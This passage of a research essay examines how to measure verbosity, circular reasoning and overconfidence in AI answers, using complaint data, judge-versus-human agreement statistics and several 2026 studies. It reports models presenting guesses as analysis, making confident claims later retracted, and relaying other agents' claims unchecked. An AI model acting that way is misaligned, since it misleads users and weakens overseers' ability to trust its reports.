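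Complaints like these also overrepresent faults that are easy to notice. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people padded answers and another 100 people confident wrong answers. Everyone in the first group notices the padding, but only 20 in the second notice the error. If a tenth of those who notice a fault report it, the developer receives ten complaints about padding and two about errors, although the two faults were equally common. Users don't report false claims that they believe, or guesses that happen to be right.

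Complaints can also rise because more people are using a product or because others have started complaining publicly. Anthropic says it initially struggled to distinguish the reports about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The complaints turned out to have real causes, but users hadn't identified them in their reports.

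Developers can turn user complaints into tests, but a test made only from an old model's failures can make a new model look far better even if it is no better overall. For example, the two models might each fail on 10 percent of requests, with unrelated failures. On that test, the old model would fail every time and the new one only 10 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, has a separate section on cases that users flagged. OpenAI warns that error rates on a harmful-content test built from difficult real conversations don't represent average use.

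### What developers choose to publish

Developers also decide which internal results outsiders see. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions and records. Mythos 5 found the draft honest and often self-critical, but judged that it understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Those measurements suggested that this happened more often than usual in early use. The review also found that the draft left out evidence that Opus 5 could pass on claims from other AI agents without checking them.

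Anthropic revised the draft, published the criticism and said that it would develop better measures of overconfidence. The company did not have to be this open, and outsiders might not otherwise know that the measurements exist. But the published section on early use describes the retractions without the figures. The reviewer was also Anthropic's own model, and its instructions allowed for leaving out commercially sensitive information and findings that the company did not consider well enough established.

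Full Fact argues for outside auditors with access to the companies' systems. An organisation without that access is free to publish whatever it finds, but it sees only the model's answers. If B was the right answer to the cube puzzle, such an organisation would have seen a correct answer with a plausible explanation, and no sign that the model had guessed.

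## Whether the faults can be told apart from one another and from error

Two people could reasonably label the cube-puzzle answer differently. One might call it overconfident because the model presented a guess as the result of an analysis, while the other might call it circular because saying that only one option fits is hardly a reason to choose it.

Anyone counting these faults needs to know whether raters agree that a fault is present and can distinguish it from the others. The count should also provide information that an accuracy score doesn't, which it wouldn't if the fault appeared in every wrong answer and in no right one.

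### Failures that fit two categories

Beesetty's comparison of human and automatic labels began as an ordinary study of how models fail. Twelve models solved school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, inspected 2,316 of their solutions for several kinds of failure. Two kinds turned out to matter most:

- collapse, in which the model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it
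- drift, in which the early steps are right but a later mistake spoils the rest.

Suppose a taxi charges more per mile after the first five miles. A model that notes this but then calculates the whole fare at the lower rate fits both descriptions. Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1 percent) had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of these combined collapse with drift.

The program nevertheless gave each failure a single label, checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When collapse came first, it was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty moved drift to the front and changed nothing else, drift became the most common in eleven. The table shows four of the models.

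| Model | Failures fitting more than one category | Most common label, collapse first | Most common label, drift first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5% | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.7% | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 72.3% | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% |

Across all possible orders, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent. The higher figure includes every failure with evidence of collapse, and the lower one only those with no evidence of any other category. The 50-point gap is the share of failures with evidence of both collapse and another category. Weak models had more overlap between categories than strong ones, but even among the eight models with at least 10 percent accuracy, 38.7 percent of failures fitted more than one category.

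Claude Sonnet 5 had by far the least overlap, but it was also the judge of its own solutions. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or as the judge it may have been more likely to give them a single explanation.

### Agreement beyond chance

Beesetty then had native speakers assess 179 of the solutions. They considered 142 wrong and said whether each of these fitted a description of collapse. The judge had already looked for the same thing.

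| | Person: yes | Person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the people agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 solutions, or 50.7 percent. That sounds like moderate agreement, but two raters who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

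Chance agreement depends on how often each rater says yes. Here the judge said yes to 94 of the 142 solutions and the people to 52:

> both say yes by chance = 94/142 × 52/142 = 0.242
>
> both say no by chance = 48/142 × 90/142 = 0.214
>
> chance agreement = 0.242 + 0.214 = 0.457 (before rounding)
>
> kappa = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.093 (before rounding)

That is barely above 0, the level expected by chance. The judge and the people agreed on whether the answers were correct 97.8 percent of the time (kappa 0.932), so they could evidently read the solutions equally well.

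The category might have been too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or the judge might have applied it differently from people. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions without seeing the first labels. The second group marked 21 solutions as unclear. On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two groups of people and no higher than 0.094 between either group and the judge. Counting every "unclear" as a yes lowers the agreement between people to 0.467, still far higher than their agreement with the judge.

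### The same judge with different instructions

The problem was mostly in the judge's instructions. Beesetty had Claude Sonnet 5 label the solutions again, using the exact text that the people had received. Its kappa with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where both gave a definite label. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

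- The original ones also counted details that the model had invented, while the human ones counted only details it had noticed.
- The original ones told the judge to search every solution for each kind of failure, while people answered a single yes-or-no question about solutions they already considered wrong.
- Only the human ones gave an example.
- The original ones told the judge to assess the solution against the reference answer.

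Beesetty changed all four at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The shared example may also have raised the agreement between the two groups of people, since both could have looked for cases that resembled it.

Comparing the judge with another model would not have revealed the problem, because two models can agree by misreading the same instructions in the same way. Under the original instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.333 with the judge but at most 0.090 with either group of people.

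Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. In one problem, a man's dogs have puppies with spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The reference answer was 89 percent, but the translated text supported 11 percent, which was the answer in the Bengali solutions. The judge faulted the models for ignoring the missing detail and found collapse in 27 of 32 solutions across two versions of the problem in the two languages. The two groups of people found it in 4 and 8.

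Over the whole sample, the judge used the collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first group of people. Outside the set of questions that contained this problem, the ratio was only 1.17. Kappa was low there too, at 0.180, so the judge and the people were applying the label to different solutions even though they used it about equally often.

### What carries over to verbosity, circularity and overconfidence

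Collapse is not one of the three faults, so the kappa of 0.093 does not measure how well raters agree on circular arguments or padding. All the solutions were also to school mathematics problems, and people considered the category only when an answer was wrong. Verbosity and circular reasoning often occur in right answers, where they might be easier or harder to label.

The effect of the checking order does carry over, because it arises whenever a program gives an answer the first label that fits and the labels overlap, as the three faults do. For example, the circular answer about Venus says the planet spins backwards because its rotation is opposite. That reason could be deleted without losing any information, so the answer is verbose as well as circular. A program would count it under whichever of the two faults it checked for first.

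Beesetty's results also show that poor agreement between a judge and people isn't enough reason to reject a category. The instructions may be at fault, and checking this requires a second group of people.

### Judges that find different defects

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models examine the same reasoning trace. Each model first worked alone, listing the defects it found, the step where each occurred and how serious it was. The models then discussed their findings, or one model merged them.

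The jurors often flagged different steps. They checked 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Depending on the jury, the steps flagged by most jurors included 38 to 63 percent of the errors, while the steps flagged by at least one juror included 63 to 88 percent. Results also varied between three runs of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, which found 74 percent of the errors when pooled but only 52 percent by majority vote.

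Most of the pooled flags were right (72 to 81 percent), so the jurors disagreed largely because each had missed errors that another had found. Beesetty's judge instead used a label too freely. Either problem can cause low agreement, so researchers need to look at the cases before deciding how to fix it.

Wang and colleagues also sorted defects into 56 types, which a language model derived from traces on problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. They counted the defects that a jury of four models found in 1,920 traces by the model Nemotron 3 Super. The table shows the most common type and five that are close to the faults discussed here.

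| Type of defect | Number | Share of 3,384 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning from a false premise | 927 | 27.4% |
| Unproven assumption treated as fact | 122 | 3.6% |
| Circular or self-referential checking | 25 | 0.7% |
| Answer given without derivation | 23 | 0.7% |
| Verbose repetition without progress | 21 | 0.6% |
| Infinite loop or cycling | 5 | 0.1% |

So a list of defects can include separate entries for circularity, verbosity and loops, but these numbers aren't reliable rates. The jurors had instructions never to rate wordy presentation as major or fatal, and to leave out any criticism that wasn't highly specific, so they may have ignored a lot of padding. Each defect also got only one type, so long reasoning from a false premise didn't count as verbosity, even though the solution would usually be better without it. The researchers warn that they did not validate the types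 and that another run could produce different ones.

No type specifically covers overconfidence. The closest is treating an unproven assumption as fact, but that type would also include a proof that assumes its own conclusion.

### Defects in right answers

The same traces give some idea of whether defects reveal more than accuracy does.

| Final answer | At least one defect | No defects |
|---|---|---|
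| Right | 505 | 1,031 |
| Wrong | 372 | 12 |

Traces with wrong answers had more defects, averaging 4.86 each, compared with 0.99 for traces with right answers. But more than half of the traces with a defect (505 of 877) still ended in the right answer.

Some of those 505 are probably false alarms. Roughly two in five steps in the human-marked solutions were faulty. Traces with correct answers presumably contain fewer faults, so a larger share of the flags on them would be mistaken.

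A further experiment suggests that the jury's descriptions contain useful information. Nemotron attempted the 877 flagged problems again, given its earlier trace and the jury's comments. Its accuracy rose from 57.6 percent to 71.2 percent when the comments only identified the suspect steps, and to 76.2 percent when they also described what was wrong and how serious it was. The experiment did not test a second attempt without comments, so the comments may not explain the whole improvement. The descriptions also sometimes revealed a corrected value.

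### Which habits go with right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked a related question about habits of reasoning, good and bad. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, and each trace could have any number of labels. For each label, the researchers calculated what they call lift:

> lift = accuracy when the habit is present − accuracy when it is absent

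These are the results for five of the habits in the 8,282 traces from text-only models.

| Habit | Right when present | Right when absent | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Expressing doubt | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |
| Skipping necessary steps | 23.1% | 72.2% | −49.1 |
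| Constructing the reasoning after choosing the answer | 24.8% | 76.3% | −51.5 |

The last habit, which the researchers call post-hoc rationalization, is close to what happened with the cube puzzle. It resembles circular reasoning because the model starts from its conclusion, but it isn't always circular. Someone who remembers the answer to a problem and then finds a sound proof of it has worked backwards without assuming anything that needed proof. About 575 of the 2,317 traces with this label had right answers, so an accuracy score would have missed the fault in roughly a quarter of them.

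However, GPT-4o had the correct answer while it was labelling. An argument for a wrong answer will look like a rationalization to a judge that has the correct one, so the true difference in accuracy may be smaller.

The label for well-matched confidence has the same problem. A model that writes "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 12" after weak reasoning has matched its confidence to its reasoning, even if the correct answer is 15. Yet GPT-4o gave this label to only 0.6 percent of traces with wrong answers, probably because it treated being wrong as a sign of poor calibration. But the label didn't depend on correctness alone, because only 3.4 percent of the traces that reached a right answer by faulty reasoning received it.

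Nyandwi and colleagues checked the labels against three other judge models. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 to 0.79 for expressing doubt and 0.56 to 0.81 for well-matched confidence. If those models also saw the correct answers, some of the agreement could come from the shared answer key.

Difficulty could also explain these differences, as it could for wordy replies. To control for it, the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared the answers within each problem. Expressing doubt now made no difference to accuracy in the reasoning version of the model (+0.6 points), but still went with lower accuracy in the ordinary version (−9.4 points). Well-matched confidence kept a large advantage in both versions, but this comparison can't remove the influence of the answer key.

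Telling a model to doubt everything seems to make it less accurate. When a prompt instructed the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.2 percent on one set of mathematics problems and from 58.4 to 46.3 percent on another. The prompt also called for caveats and notes of confusion, so doubt may not be the only cause.

### Uncertainty as a common cause

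Verbosity, loops and confident guesses might all be things a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that wordier replies go with more uncertainty, which fits this idea. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader version of the argument, describing repetition, rambling and invented facts as fallbacks that models use when their knowledge runs out.

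In their main test, the researchers asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The models typically gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger models and those with more training invented more. When the researchers asked about made-up people, the share of invented items rose from about 15 percent in the smallest models to over 30 percent in the larger ones.

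Some of this trade-off is arithmetic, since every item in a list of 25 must be correct, invented or repeated. But when the length was not fixed, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than smaller ones (9.7 compared with 16.4) and invented more (6.2 compared with 2.9).

Raising the temperature also made the models repeat themselves less, invent more and give fewer correct items. A setting that prevents loops could therefore replace them with false statements, which are harder to notice.

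The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and tested only factual recall. They didn't measure how certain the invented facts sounded, or test for circular arguments or padding around a correct answer.

Uncertainty can't explain every case of these faults, either. Models add paragraphs after naming the capital of France, a question they can surely answer, and the Phi-4 models looped after already finding the answer. Preference training can reward extra length, and accuracy scoring can reward guessing, whether or not the two have a common origin. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same questions with and without the fact it needs. If ignorance causes all three faults, supplying the fact should reduce all of them, but padding that comes from training should remain.

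*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures in which a model commits early to a wrong path from those in which it stays uncertain throughout. The first kind might produce overconfident answers and the second long or looping traces, but the study didn't label answers for these faults.

The researchers used the entropy of each model's token probabilities, and similar signs of uncertainty, to predict which answers would be wrong. They did this first with the opening part of each trace (between 128 and 2,048 tokens) and then with the whole trace. If the opening part gave better predictions, they classed the failures as early commitment. If the whole trace did, they classed them as persistent uncertainty. They excluded any text after the final answer so that it wouldn't affect the result.

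Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 fell into the first class and 9 into the second. The same model could fall into different classes on different tests. GPT-OSS-20B's failures, for example, looked like early commitment on one set of mathematics problems and persistent uncertainty on an easier set.

The evidence for two distinct processes is weaker than the paper's statistics make it look. The paper reports that the opening part gave better predictions in all 14 cases of early commitment, with a very small p-value. But this result was guaranteed, because a combination counted as early commitment only if its opening part gave better predictions. The average advantage was also only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after the researchers picked the best of several opening lengths.

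Thoria and colleagues collected 15 answers per question and found that agreement between the answers predicted errors much better than token probabilities did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42. This was true even for a model they had classed as committing early. If such a model starts on a wrong path, it should give the same wrong answer each time, which would make agreement a poor warning sign. The model was only a weak example of its class, so a stronger one might behave differently.

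### A scoring sheet

A rater can record the faults without deciding which is the main one. Here is an answer to the earlier question about Venus and Mars that has all three:

> Great question! The answer is Venus. It spins backwards because it turns the opposite way to most planets, which is the result of a giant collision early in its history.

A completed sheet for it might look like this:

| Item | What to record | This answer |
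|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right, wrong or unknown, for each part of the question | Planet right, cause unknown |
| Verbosity | Words the reader could do without | "Great question!" and "because it turns the opposite way to most planets" (11 words) |
| Circular reason | The conclusion and the reason that restates it | Spins backwards, because it turns the opposite way |
| Overconfidence | Each claim that goes beyond the evidence | The collision, stated as fact |
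| Unclear | Any fault the rater can't decide on | None |

The clause about turning the opposite way is deliberately listed under both verbosity and circularity, so that a researcher can report how often each fault occurs and how often two occur together. Neither figure depends on the order of the rows. Quoting the words also lets a second rater check the label.

A separate rater or a program should judge accuracy. The person labelling faults needs to know what the evidence supports to judge overconfidence, but knowing whether an answer was marked right or wrong could influence their other labels, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

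Before using a judge model, researchers should have two people label a sample independently and calculate kappa for each fault. The judge should then get the same instructions as the people. The sample needs enough likely examples of each fault, because when a fault is rare, kappa can be low despite high agreement, and a single changed label can alter it substantially. If two raters each find two circular arguments in 100 answers, and only one of these is the same, they agree on 98 answers but kappa is only 0.49.

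Comparisons should also take difficulty into account. In this invented example, verbose and concise answers are equally accurate on easy questions and equally accurate on hard ones:

| Questions | Verbose answers that are right | Concise answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

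The verbose answers look 30 points worse overall only because the model was verbose more often on hard questions. Nyandwi and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing several answers to the same question.

Length needs similar care, since a longer answer contains more claims and so has more chances to overstate one. For overconfidence and circular reasoning, researchers can compare answers of similar length or count faults per claim. This doesn't work for verbosity, because matching answers by length can hide padding. Researchers should instead compare answers that contain the same necessary information, as in Soumik's padding experiment, and let the length vary.
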